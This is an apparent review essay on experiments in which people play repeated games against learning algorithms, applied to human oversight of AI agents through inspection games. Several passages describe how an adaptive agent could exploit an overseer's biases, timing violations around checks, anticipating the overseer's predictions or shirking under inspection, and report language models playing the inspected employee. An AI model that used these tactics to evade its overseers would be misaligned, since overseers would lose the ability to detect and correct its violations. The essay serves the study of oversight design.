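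Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, explain the wave by a search for patterns. People think back to earlier moments when the latest outcomes were the same as now, and choose what worked best then. Erev illustrates this with a gamble that wins 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 points otherwise, so it loses slightly on average. Suppose a person compares the last three outcomes with earlier runs of three. By trial 64, they have about 44 similar moments to draw on after three wins, but fewer than five after a loss and two wins. Probably none of those few was followed by another loss, so the gamble looks profitable about 59% of the time after a loss and two wins, compared with just under 50% after three wins.

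*Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, a reply to a comment by Plonsky and Teodorescu, disputes this explanation and attributes the variation in people's choices to uncertainty about their own preferences.

An adaptive agent could learn to follow one violation with another while the overseer is less vigilant. But if the pattern-seeking account is right, this would work only for a while against an overseer who sees every outcome. After a few repetitions, the overseer would have seen a second violation follow in similar situations, and would start checking after the first.

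### When a decision hides its own outcome

Plonsky and Erev found no wave after rare losses when people saw only the payoff of the option they had chosen, which psychologists call partial feedback. Overseers often have to work with partial feedback too. If they block an action without investigating it, they never learn whether it would have done harm, so blocking tends to make them too cautious. Approving actions without checking them tends to make overseers too trusting, because they may never see a violation.

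This excess caution is an example of what Jerker Denrell and James March called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, even a cold one. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* describes the mechanism. People abandon an option after a very bad outcome, so they get no more experience that could show them its true value. People who overrate an option keep choosing it, so further experience can correct them.

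Suppose 10% of the database changes an agent proposes will fail, and they are worth allowing as long as fewer than 20% fail. The overseer blocks all further database changes as soon as failures exceed 20% of those tried so far. A single failure among the first four changes is enough to trigger the block, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. About a third of overseers who follow this rule would therefore block changes that are worth allowing, and they wouldn't discover the mistake because blocked changes produce no outcomes to learn from.

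*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds in simulations that the effect is stronger in learners who give recent outcomes more weight or who rarely try the option that currently looks worse. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* points out that the effect also depends on feedback about the option not taken. An overseer could get some of that feedback by running a sample of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system.

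Better feedback would not remove all the excess caution. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which a risky option became either better or worse over time. The figures show how often participants chose the better option in the second period.

| Feedback | Risk had improved | Risk had worsened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of both options | 52% | 64% | 12 points |
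| Payoff of the chosen option only | 44% | 67% | 23 points |

Even with full feedback, people were slower to take advantage of a risky option that had improved than to avoid one that had got worse. Missing feedback roughly doubled this gap. An overseer may similarly be quicker to tighten checks on an agent that has got worse than to relax them on one that has improved.

A single bad outcome can lead people to abandon a good choice. In *Once bitten, twice shy*, participants played two rounds of blackjack. When feedback made them regret a good decision in the first round, almost half switched to a worse one in the second. The same happened when the second round was a different game, so an incident with one kind of action might make an overseer stricter about others.

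Hidden violations have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent violates in 20% of rounds, and the overseer checks 25% of rounds at random and never learns of violations in the others. The overseer sees a violation in 5% of rounds. If they treat the unchecked rounds as clean, they will think the violation rate is 5% and check less. Once they check only 5% of rounds, they will see a violation in 1%. They could avoid this mistake by dividing the violations they find by the number of checks, which gives the true rate of 20% on average. But this works only if they check at random, because checking the most suspicious actions would make their estimate of the overall rate too high.

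### Trusting an agent in order to learn about it

An overseer who has blocked a kind of action can often find out whether the agent has improved only by allowing some of those actions again. Collins and Juvina (2021) argue more generally, in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, that people have to trust a new partner before they have evidence, because otherwise the partner can't show that it is trustworthy. They also argue that it can be useful to give a partner another chance after it has failed. These opportunities would be lost if trust always matched the evidence so far.

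One experiment tested how people extend trust in a game of 120 rounds. In each round, participants divided 40 points between themselves and three partners. Each point they sent became four, and the partner could return some of these. All three partners were computer programs. Half the participants believed they were people, but this made little difference to the results. For the first 70 rounds, each partner returned 75% of what it received, so a participant who sent 10 points got 30 back. One partner was available in every round, another in about one round in three, and the third in about one round in six. Participants sent more and more to the partner that was always available and less to the others, although all three were equally trustworthy.

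The partners then began returning only 25%, so participants broke even on average. Within about three rounds, participants sharply reduced what they sent to the always-available partner and temporarily sent more to the other two. Collins and Juvina interpret this as an attempt to build trust with partners that participants had previously distrusted. A simpler explanation is that the less available partners had always been generous, and after three rounds many participants would not yet have seen them return less, so it was reasonable to send them more.

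The experiment also can't show that extra trust improves outcomes, because the programs did not respond to it. The sample was small, too. Collins and Juvina recruited 44 people and excluded the 11 whose data looked most erratic.

The argument for extra trust still applies to an overseer who can only approve or block. It is weaker when the overseer can check whether an action is harmful before allowing it, because they can then learn about the agent without taking the risk. An adaptive agent could also behave well just long enough to pass the trial, like the late defectors that Perret and colleagues modelled.

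### When outcomes arrive late

Harm may become apparent only after many further actions. Losses build up in the meantime, and the overseer then has to work out which earlier decisions caused the harm.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem using a naval battle game. Each participant commanded five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many to send to defend their own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser advised them on defence and another on attack. Participants saw a running score but learned the result only after a series of connected decisions. The analysis covers 26 people who played six games each.

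Participants shifted toward more defensive strategies after heavy losses than after large gains, although the difference was modest (rank correlation 0.30, p = 0.043). There was no reliable difference after milder results.

People often did not make the most useful changes. The timing of defence had the greatest effect on scores, and sending defenders out late and gradually worked best. But after a bad game, many participants kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. Similarly, an overseer who learns of a data leak a week late might add checks on outgoing messages when an earlier change to access permissions caused the leak.

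This conclusion needs some caution because Parakh and Feigh worked out the best strategy from the scores in the experiment and did not analyse participants' own explanations of what went wrong. An easier game always followed a hard one, so some changes of strategy after heavy losses may have been responses to the new game. The advisers had finished their training before the experiment, so they did not adapt to participants.

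People also seem less sure what to learn from failure than from success. In a pilot study reported in *Learning in a noisy world* (Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo, 2026), 412 people read the same message asking a seller for a discount. Some learned that it had worked and others that it had not. On a five-point scale, those who thought it had worked rated it as more informative (3.46 against 2.71) and were more certain that they knew why they got that result (3.21 against 2.61). This could explain why people change their behaviour after a failure without changing the right thing. It also suggests that an overseer who approves a risky action without reading it, and sees no harm, may take the lucky result as proof of good judgement. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested whether lucky successes impair learning more than unlucky failures.

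### Frequent checks and heavy penalties

Those being inspected may also rely on small samples. *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) describes four studies with 816 people who could earn more by reporting false results. At first nobody checked the reports. Then the researchers began checking some at random and fining people for false ones. One group faced frequent checks with small fines and another faced rare checks with large fines, but the expected penalty was the same. Frequent checks reduced cheating more in every study, even when participants knew the size of the fine in advance.

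Small samples can explain the result. A 2% chance of a fine of 50 and a 10% chance of a fine of 10 both average 1 per violation. But someone who recalls ten past violations has an 82% chance of remembering no fines at the 2% rate, compared with 35% at the 10% rate. The advantage of frequent checks disappeared when checks were moderately likely. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, raising the enforcement rate by a few percentage points can greatly reduce violations when that rate is below 10%. An overseer who already checks 25% of actions would probably gain less from the same increase.

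These studies are evidence about how people behave when they are overseen. The researchers set the checking rate, so no participant had to decide whether another check was worthwhile. Frequent checks are effective because people rely on small samples, but for the same reason a human overseer would also be tempted to stop checking once the checks found little.

An AI agent doesn't necessarily share this weakness. If its developer trains it on 10,000 violations with a 2% chance of a penalty, the data will contain about 200 penalties, and training can take all of them into account. An agent that learns only from notes on its last ten violations would usually have no record of a penalty, like a person who remembers only ten.

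## Experiments in which people play against learning algorithms

Researchers can separate a person's learning from the opponent's by using an algorithm as the opponent. They know the algorithm's rule, so they can work out how it would have responded if the person had chosen differently. They can also see which side exploits the other. No person in these experiments oversees the algorithm. In the one experiment that uses an inspection game, the person plays the employee and the computer plays the inspector.

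### Computers that learn like an average person

*Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) used two games whose only equilibrium is mixed. In Pursue-Evade, the evader pays the pursuer 1 point if both choose Left, 2 points if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, each player chooses Left two thirds of the time. In Gamble-Safe, each player can take 1 point for certain or gamble for 2 points or nothing, depending on the other player's choice. At equilibrium, each player gambles half the time.

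The parameters for a reinforcement learning algorithm and a version of experience-weighted attraction (EWA) came from games of 100 or 200 rounds between people. New participants then played each other for 23 rounds before a computer running one of the algorithms replaced each person's opponent without warning. Thirty people faced each algorithm in the game Pursue-Evade, and 24 faced the reinforcement learner in Gamble-Safe.

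The computers responded to imbalances in people's play. In four of the six combinations of game, role and algorithm, the more a person favoured one choice, the further the computer moved toward the best reply, with absolute correlations between 0.58 and 0.98. But the computers adjusted too little to profit. One participant in Gamble-Safe always took the certain point. The best reply would have earned the computer 2 points every round, but the computer chose it only about 70% of the time. No algorithm earned significantly more than people in the same role, and two earned significantly less. EWA evaders, for instance, lost 0.72 points a round, compared with 0.67 for human evaders.

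People did not exploit the algorithms much either. In most roles they played about as they did against other people. Shachat and Swarthout attribute the algorithms' lower earnings to the randomness built into the algorithms' choices rather than to clever human play.

An AI agent that responded this weakly would gain little from a lax overseer, but it would also be hard to deter. Suppose the agent in the worked inspection game applies the logit rule, with a sensitivity of 1, to the true average payoff of violating. It violates 73% of the time if the overseer never checks, and still violates 49% of the time if the overseer checks 26% of actions, which is enough to stop a perfectly responsive agent. The overseer's best steady checking rate is then about 77%, with an average loss of 0.90 a round instead of the 0.26 against a perfectly responsive agent, so leading is worth much less against an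 agent that responds erratically.

### How well people detect patterns

People do better against opponents that deviate clearly from equilibrium. Shachat and Swarthout describe a 1962 experiment in which Lieberman played the equilibrium mix for 100 rounds and then, without telling participants, switched to choosing each option half the time. Participants' rate of best replies rose from about 20% just after the switch to about 70% by the end of another 100 rounds. In Shachat and Swarthout's earlier experiment, people began to exploit a computer that chose at fixed odds only when those odds differed from the equilibrium by more than 15%. An overseer may therefore miss a small rise in an agent's violation rate, and may take dozens of rounds to respond fully to a large one.

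Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, compared opponents that people could and could not exploit. In each of two experiments, 40 people played four blocks of 90 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. In two blocks, the computer chose at random. In the other two, it followed a simple rule 70% of the time and chose at random otherwise. In the first experiment, the rule was to switch to the move that its previous move beats.

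Participants in the first experiment won 33% of rounds against the random computer and 49% against the one that followed a rule. A player who knew the rule could have won about 80%, so on average people achieved about a third of the possible improvement. They made the best choice most often after a win and least often after a loss. Raising the points at stake did not change how they played. If overseers learn in the same way, they will be worst at using what they know about an agent just after they fail to stop a violation.

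When people played against the random computer, their choices as a group were also close to random. Being predictable was no disadvantage against this computer, so the result does not show that people can be unpredictable whenever they need to be.

A learning algorithm can be predictable even if its behaviour keeps changing. Shachat and Swarthout report that in a 1967 experiment by Messick, people earned substantially more than the equilibrium payoff against fictitious play, and even more when the algorithm used only the last five rounds.

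An overseer who could predict an agent this well would need few checks in the worked inspection game. Suppose the agent violates whenever the checking rate it remembers is below 25%, and the overseer checks only when a violation is coming. The overseer then catches every violation by checking half of all rounds if the agent remembers only the last round, a third if it remembers five, and about a quarter if it remembers everything. The overseer's average loss falls from 0.50 to about 0.25 a round as the agent's memory lengthens, because each check deters the agent for longer. But the calculation assumes perfect prediction, and Sundvall and Dyson's participants were far from that even with a simple rule.

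### People who teach the algorithm

Strategic teaching aims to change what an opponent will do later, not just to predict it. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) tested for it in a market with two firms, one run by a person and the other by a computer. In each of 40 rounds, both firms chose how much to produce. The price was 109 minus their total output, but never below zero, and each unit cost 1 to make.

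At equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296 points. A firm can do better by committing to 54 units. The other firm's best reply is then 27, so the leader earns 1,458 and the follower 729.

Of the 681 first-time players, 631 played online for a place on a high-score list and 50 played in a laboratory for money. They knew their opponent was a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which one.

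| Algorithm | How it chose its output | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last output | Took the lead almost at once |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to all the person's past outputs | Took the lead gradually |
| Trial and error | Kept changing output in the same direction while profit rose | Earned more than the computer |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured outputs that had paid well | Earned more than the computer, with very wide variation |
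| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | Earned less than the computer |

The first three algorithms and imitation also included some random variation to make them harder for people to identify. On average, people produced 48 units and the computers 34. Against the best-response algorithm, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players produced at least 50 units in nearly every round. One of the most successful players produced 55 units in all 40 rounds.

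Another player found something better than leading. Against the best-response computer, this player repeated a cycle of four outputs, with only slight variations.

| Player's output | Computer's output | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player flooded the market, which caused a small loss but drove the computer out for the next round. The player then profited for three rounds while the computer returned, and explained the strategy as "tricked him". This cycle averaged 1,520 points a round, compared with 1,458 for steady leadership, and the best possible cycle of this kind earns only 2 points more.

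Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who knew the computer's next output exactly, including its random part, but ignored how today's choice would affect later rounds. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against best response, trial and error, and reinforcement learning. For best response and trial and error, this is good evidence that players taught the algorithms, because even perfectly predicting the next round would have earned less. Luck mattered more against reinforcement learning. Nine of the ten highest scorers faced that algorithm, and the top scorer's opponent happened to settle on a very low output.

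In this experiment, exploiting an algorithm mostly meant earning more than the algorithm did. First-time players still earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit, on average, against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error. Repeat players did better, but the online ones had chosen to come back. People also played less aggressively when their pay depended on performance. Average output was 42 units in the laboratory sessions with performance pay and 49 online. When the researchers paid laboratory participants a flat 10 euros, output rose to 48, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the setting.

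Nobody could lead the imitating algorithm. Whenever the price is above the cost of production, the firm with the higher output earns more, so the algorithm copies it. If a person produces 54 units, the algorithm soon produces 54 too, and neither makes any profit. Some people adapted by getting the algorithm to produce less. The share who opened with low outputs against it rose from 1% of first-time players to 16% of repeat players.

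The imitation result probably doesn't apply to oversight, because the overseer and the agent have different choices, so the agent cannot copy a check. Leadership applies better, since an overseer who keeps checking at a steady rate is doing much the same as the player who produced 55 units every round. But that player saw a good profit in nearly every round, whereas an overseer who deters violations sees check after check find nothing, so people may find steady checking much harder to keep up.

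### Algorithms that match or beat people

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) tested S++, an algorithm that, unlike those in the market experiment, plans ahead. S++ chooses among ready-made strategies, some that lead and some that follow. It tracks whether each earns the payoff it should and drops those that look unpromising. This lets it adapt within 100 rounds, whereas many older learning algorithms need hundreds or thousands.

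Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, each played four games of 50 to 57 rounds. Their opponents included other people, S++, and an older algorithm that learned how its opponent tended to respond to the last round and used this to plan its moves. Participants did not know which kind of opponent they were facing. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earned 0.60 if both cooperated and 0.20 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 1 and the other player nothing. The other three games also rewarded players who found a compromise.

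Against people, S++ earned about as much as other people did, and the older algorithm earned less. Against either algorithm, S++ generally earned more than people did. Pairs of S++ players also earned more overall than pairs of people, who often failed to reach a mutually beneficial compromise. These results are mainly about cooperation. They suggest that an agent with foresight might quickly find a good arrangement with an overseer whose interests partly match its own, but they do not show that S++ could evade an inspector.

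In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues studied a conflict closer to inspection. Their 304 participants played hackers who, in each of 50 rounds, attacked one of five computers on a network or passed. A successful attack earned 10 to 20 points. If the defence had turned that computer into a decoy, the attacker lost 5 to 20 points. Participants could see what each computer was worth, but after an attack they learned only their own result. About 100 people faced each of three defences.

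| Defence | People's average score | Expected score with the best fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| The same decoys every round | 612 | 750 |
| Decoys drawn at random with equilibrium odds | 248 | 447 |
| Decoys chosen by an adaptive algorithm | 173 | no fixed best target |

The adaptive algorithm favoured decoys that had often caught attackers, but also returned to those it had tried less. It had no model of the attacker and made no random choices after its opening rounds. People still found it the hardest to learn, because the best target kept changing and they saw too little to keep track of it.

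Simple rules did much better than people against the same defence. An attacker that repeated every successful attack and switched at random after every failure averaged 292 points in simulations, and three other standard learning rules averaged between 265 and 332. A model of human memory averaged 199, much closer to the human score. The adaptive defence therefore did well against the way people learn but was not especially strong in general.

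In this game, people again take the role of the AI agent, and the algorithm inspects them. An overseer could use the algorithm's method by concentrating checks on the kinds of action that have produced violations, while still sampling the others. But the results suggest that people would do badly if they had to find violations that an adaptive agent kept moving.

### A person as the inspected employee

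The experiment most like the worked inspection game is in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (mentalization means working out what others believe and intend). Sixty-seven people played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer employer that they believed was another person. They earned up to £5 on top of their hourly pay, depending on their results across several tasks.

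The computer employer followed the influence model, with settings taken from earlier human play. It gave the employee's latest choice a weight of 0.3, so an observation lost half its influence in about two rounds. Its own influence on the employee had a weight of 0.1.

An employee can exploit this inspector by working for a round or two, which leads the inspector to predict more work and inspect less, and then shirking. People worked in about 34% of rounds and switched between working and shirking from one round to the next 45.5% of the time. The influence model described their choices better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play, or a model in which each person works at a fixed rate. People who allowed more for their own influence on the inspector switched more and earned more.

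The influence model fit people's choices best, but only by a small margin. The published scores imply that both it and the model with no learning gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, and the gap between them was a little over two standard errors. When the researchers used the influence model to simulate whole sessions, the simulated employees worked 35% of the time, switched 48% of the time, and earned nearly as much as the real ones. The model therefore reproduces average behaviour well but is little help in predicting what a particular person will do next.

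These people played the inspected employee, not the inspector. Their results show that people can learn to influence someone who checks on them, but not how people learn when to check, or whether they would notice that an employee was working only to reduce inspections.

The study also put language models in the employee's role, which is the role of an AI agent under oversight. The researchers tested most of them with two prompts, a plain one and one that asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway, received only the plain prompt.

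| Employee | Average points, plain prompt | Average points, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

People averaged about 27 points. GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from them, and the influence model described both best. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round with the plain prompt, but played much more strategically when asked for a prediction. A test of how an agent behaves under inspection could therefore give misleading results if it used only one prompt.

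Because the employer's settings came from human play, this test also gives a rough idea of how a language model would do against a human-like overseer. By 2025, some models could do as well as people against such an overseer. But the overseer in this test had fixed habits, and a real one might change them after noticing the pattern.

### Opponents that think further ahead

In the study's second game, 184 people played rock-paper-scissors online in three blocks of 40 rounds, again believing that their opponents were people. They gained 1 point for a win, lost 1 for a loss, and got 0 for a draw. In each block, they played a computer opponent with a different depth of reasoning.

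- At level 0, the computer tended to repeat the moves it had made most often, with more weight on recent ones.
- At level 1, it predicted what a level-0 player would do and chose the move that beats it.
- At level 2, it predicted what a level-1 player would do and chose the move that beats that.

A player has to reason exactly one level deeper than any of these opponents to beat it. People's average payoff fell by about 0.03 points a round for each additional level of the opponent's reasoning. GPT-5 earned more than people at every level, and its payoff rose by nearly 0.06 points a round per level. Its lead over people was about 0.18 points a round larger against the deepest opponent than against the simplest. DeepSeek earned less than people overall, and its payoff fell sharply as the opponent's reasoning deepened.

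The researchers used the CHASE model to estimate how deep each player thought the opponent's reasoning was. By this measure, people adapted well to level 0 opponents, partly to level 1, and not to level 2, while GPT-5 adapted to all three. These estimates are uncertain because CHASE yielded no clear estimate of the player's belief in almost half of the rounds. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score reliably higher.

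GPT-5 had some advantages unrelated to depth of reasoning. It could see the last ten rounds and take as long as it needed, while people had three seconds and no record of earlier rounds. Each copy of GPT-5 also faced only one opponent, whereas people had to adjust to a new one twice. An overseer with a log of the agent's actions and time to read it might do better than these participants, but nobody has compared people with GPT-5 when both have the same information.

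An agent that can tell how far ahead its overseer is thinking would be hard to control by prediction alone. Suppose the overseer expects the agent to break a rule just after an unchecked action, and so always checks then. An agent that reasons one step further will break the rule after a checked action instead. If the overseer checks at random, it doesn't have to predict when the agent will break a rule.

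### Beliefs about the opponent

People were much more aggressive when they knew that they faced a computer. Dürsch and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in which two people ran the firms in a similar market. Those people produced about 9% less than the equilibrium output, while people facing computers produced 33% more than equilibrium, or 17% more in the paid laboratory sessions. Knowing that the opponent was a computer may not explain the whole gap, because the earlier experiment used a slightly different price formula and lasted only 25 rounds, and the computers also behaved differently from people. People might have held back from leading a human rival because it seemed unfair or because they expected retaliation.

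In Shachat and Swarthout's experiment, by contrast, nobody told the participants about the switch to a computer, and most kept playing as before. Beliefs about an opponent can also affect how well people reason about it, since participants in Devaine and colleagues' study beat sophisticated algorithms only when they thought they were playing people.

Overseers of AI agents know that they are dealing with a machine. This might make them more willing than the employers in human inspection games to set a strict policy and keep to it, but worse at noticing that the agent is anticipating them. Participants in the inspection-game and rock-paper-scissors experiments believed that they were playing other people, so those results may overstate how much overseers would think about an agent's expectations.

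### The length of play

Many of these results depend on how long the experiment ran. People took the lead over the best-response computer almost immediately but needed much longer against fictitious play, which responds to all of the opponent's past moves. In the hacking game, the adaptive defence began to outperform the random one only after at least 20 rounds, so the two would have looked equally good in a 20-round experiment.

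Teaching an opponent means giving up points at first to gain more later, and how soon the gains make up for the loss depends on the opponent's memory. In the market game, a person who raises output from 36 to 54 units loses 324 points in the first round. The best-response computer then cuts its own output, and the person gains 162 points in each later round and so recovers the loss after two of them.

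An overseer might have to wait much longer. Suppose nobody has checked an agent for 80 rounds, and it estimates the checking rate from its whole record. If the overseer starts checking every action, the agent will stop violating only after 27 rounds, when checks make up more than a quarter of the record. If the overseer checks a random half of actions, the agent will take about 80 rounds to stop. An overseer who expected a quick response might give up and conclude that checking doesn't work.

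The agent may also get far more practice than the overseer. An algorithm that needs thousands of rounds to learn can't learn to exploit a person in a 50-round experiment. But if a developer trains one agent on the records of 100 overseers who each make 300 decisions a day, the agent gets 30,000 rounds of practice in one day.

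## Experiments that vary how fast the machine adapts

Comparing algorithms that follow different learning rules does not show how much speed matters, because the algorithms differ in other ways too. Researchers at the University of Washington kept one learning rule and varied only how fast the machine adapted. Participants moved a cursor to reduce a number that also depended on the machine's action. The task involves no checking and no harm, but it is the most direct test of whether a difference in learning speed changes who benefits.

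### The cursor game

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, recruited participants online for sessions of 10 to 14 minutes. The cursor's horizontal position set the person's action h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. The machine's action m was a number that the person never saw. A bar on the screen showed the person's current cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. The two costs were

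person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

For any given h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h, so its best reply is to copy the person. The person's best reply to m is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both sides make their best reply only when h and m are both −0.2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

If the machine always copies the person's action, the person in effect chooses both actions, and the best choice is 0.2. This makes the person the leader and the machine the follower. The machine could also lead by fixing its own action and letting the person reply.

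| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads with a fixed action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

When the person leads, their cost is 44% lower than at the Nash equilibrium, and the machine's cost is unchanged. The agent's payoff is also unchanged in the worked inspection game, averaging zero both at equilibrium and when the overseer leads.

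### A faster machine becomes a follower

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly took a step in the direction that lowered its own cost. Here the rule reduces to

new m = m + α(h − m)

where α is the adaptation rate. The machine took 60 steps a second. At α = 0.003, it needed almost 4 seconds to close half the gap between its action and the person's. At α = 0.01 it needed about 1.2 seconds, and at α = 0.1 about a tenth of a second. At α = 1 it copied the person at the next step, and at α = 0 it stayed at −0.2. Twenty people each played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates, in random order. In some trials the researchers secretly reversed left and right so that people could not memorise a good position.

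Play moved from the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowest to the outcome where the person leads when it adapted fastest. People's average action did not differ significantly from the Nash value of −0.2 at the slowest rate or from the person-led value of 0.2 at the fastest, and at each of these rates it was far from the other value.

This can happen without the person having any theory of the machine. Suppose both actions are at −0.2 and the person tries moving to −0.1. If the machine has not yet reacted, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so they move back. But if the machine copies them at once, their cost falls to 0.116, so they keep going until 0.2, where moving further no longer lowers it.

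How the person learns matters as much as how fast the machine adapts. If both sides used gradient descent and each treated the other's action as fixed, changing their speeds would not change where their actions settle. To reproduce the results, Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who tries a small move, waits while the machine takes several steps, and then judges the move by the new cost. This simulated person learns the combined effect of the move and the machine's reaction.

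The slowest condition was a special case, because the researchers had fixed the machine at its Nash action. A machine that doesn't adapt can lead if it holds the right action. If the researchers had fixed it at −0.08 instead, a person replying as well as possible would have moved to −0.16, and the machine would have been the leader.

Games between two people offer a rough comparison. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) used continuous movement games modelled on the prisoner's dilemma and rope pulling. Pairs mostly ended at Nash equilibria, whereas one person playing both sides, with one hand for each, found the cooperative solution.

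### A second study, with two cost displays

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with new costs and up to two dimensions of movement. Each version had 30 participants, who played 25-second trials at five adaptation rates. The first display showed the person's current cost as the size of a circle. As before, play ended near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and near the outcome where the person leads when it adapted quickly.

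At the middle rate, α = 0.01, people's actions ended roughly halfway between the two. A rough calculation from the game's costs suggests that people waited about one second before judging a move. Play should settle at the halfway point if people judge each move when the machine has completed about 45% of its reaction, which takes about one second at this rate. On this estimate, a machine counts as fast in the cursor game if it reacts well within a second.

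The machine's cost function was lowest, close to zero, at the middle rate. The researchers had placed the machine's optimum exactly halfway between the two equilibria, so play passed through it as the machine became faster. The result therefore does not show that a medium rate is generally best for a machine.

The second display was a map of coloured dots around the cursor. Each dot showed what the person's cost would be if they moved there and the machine's action stayed the same. With this map, people's actions shifted toward the Nash equilibrium, and their costs at the middle rate were no longer lower than at the slow rate. Isa and colleagues suggest that people followed the map more when they found it harder to anticipate the machine. A fast machine changes the colours as soon as the person moves, so the person can see the map's predictions fail, whereas with a slower machine the predictions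 hold briefly before the machine adapts.

The machine's speed of adaptation may have differed between the two displays. The researchers recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the machine took one step per sample, as it did in the earlier study, it adapted two and a half times more slowly with the map. That alone would push play toward the Nash equilibrium, so the map itself may explain only part of the shift.

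A dashboard for overseers could mislead in the same way. Suppose an overseer in the inspection game example checks 26% of actions and the agent complies. If the dashboard's predictions were calculated as if the agent would keep complying, they would show the overseer's loss falling from 0.26 a round to zero when all checks stopped. Once the agent responded, the loss would be 5 a round.

### When modelling the person backfires

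In their other two experiments, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine a reaction rule, m = Lh plus a constant, and let it change the rule between trials. The slope L is how far the machine moves for each unit the person moves. It started at 1, which is simple copying. Each experiment had a new group of 20 people, who played ten pairs of 20-second trials.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it. It added a small constant to its action in the second trial of each pair, then divided the change in h by the change in m. When the machine copies people, theory predicts a ratio of −0.2, meaning people move 0.2 units left for each unit the machine moves right. The machine then chose the slope that would minimise its cost function if people kept responding in the same way. For a ratio of −0.2, that slope is about 1.17.

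The response changed because the person's optimum has a high value of m, so a machine that reacts more strongly gives the person a reason to move further right. The machine measured the new response, raised its slope again, and repeated the process. In theory the slope settles at about 1.35, with h at 0.28 and m at 0.37. The person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060, while the machine's more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043.

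By the last pair of trials, the participants' responses and the machine's slopes did not differ significantly from the predicted values, although the participants' actions still fell slightly short. The machine estimated people's responses accurately throughout. It did worse than a machine that copied because it treated each person's response as fixed, when the response depended on the machine's own rule.

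### How a machine reached its own optimum

In the third experiment, the machine used one slope in the first trial of a pair and a slightly different slope in the second, then moved the slope in the direction that had lowered its own cost. It did not estimate people's responses, but people had 20 seconds to adjust to each slope, so its cost already reflected their adjustment.

The best slope L for the machine is 5/11, or about 0.45. When h is 0, moving right raises the person's cost directly by 2/15 per unit and lowers it through the machine's reaction by 22/75 times L. These effects cancel when L is 5/11, so the person has no reason to move away from 0. The machine's action and cost are then also 0. A medium-speed machine in the first experiment would get the same result if people happened to judge their moves when the machine was 45% of the way through its reaction.

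Over ten pairs of trials, play moved away from the outcome where the person leads and toward the machine's optimum. The machine's final cost was not significantly different from zero, although its slope was still somewhat above 5/11. This result may come from fewer people than reported, because the published t statistics are about three times the effect sizes. That ratio fits ten participants, while 20 would give a ratio of about 4.4. But other versions of the experiment had similar results, including one where the machine started with a slope of 0, nine with different optima for the machine, and one with costs of a different mathematical form.

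At the machine's optimum, the person's cost is 0.096, which is 20% more than when the person leads but a third less than at the Nash equilibrium. The harm is small because of the costs the researchers chose, and a machine could do more harm in a game where its interests conflict more sharply with the person's.

Adapting faster therefore, on its own, made the machine a follower, and an accurate model of the person's current response made it worse off. The machine gained an advantage only by choosing among reaction rules based on how well each rule worked after people had adapted to that rule. This made it a kind of leader, because it committed to a rule and the person responded.

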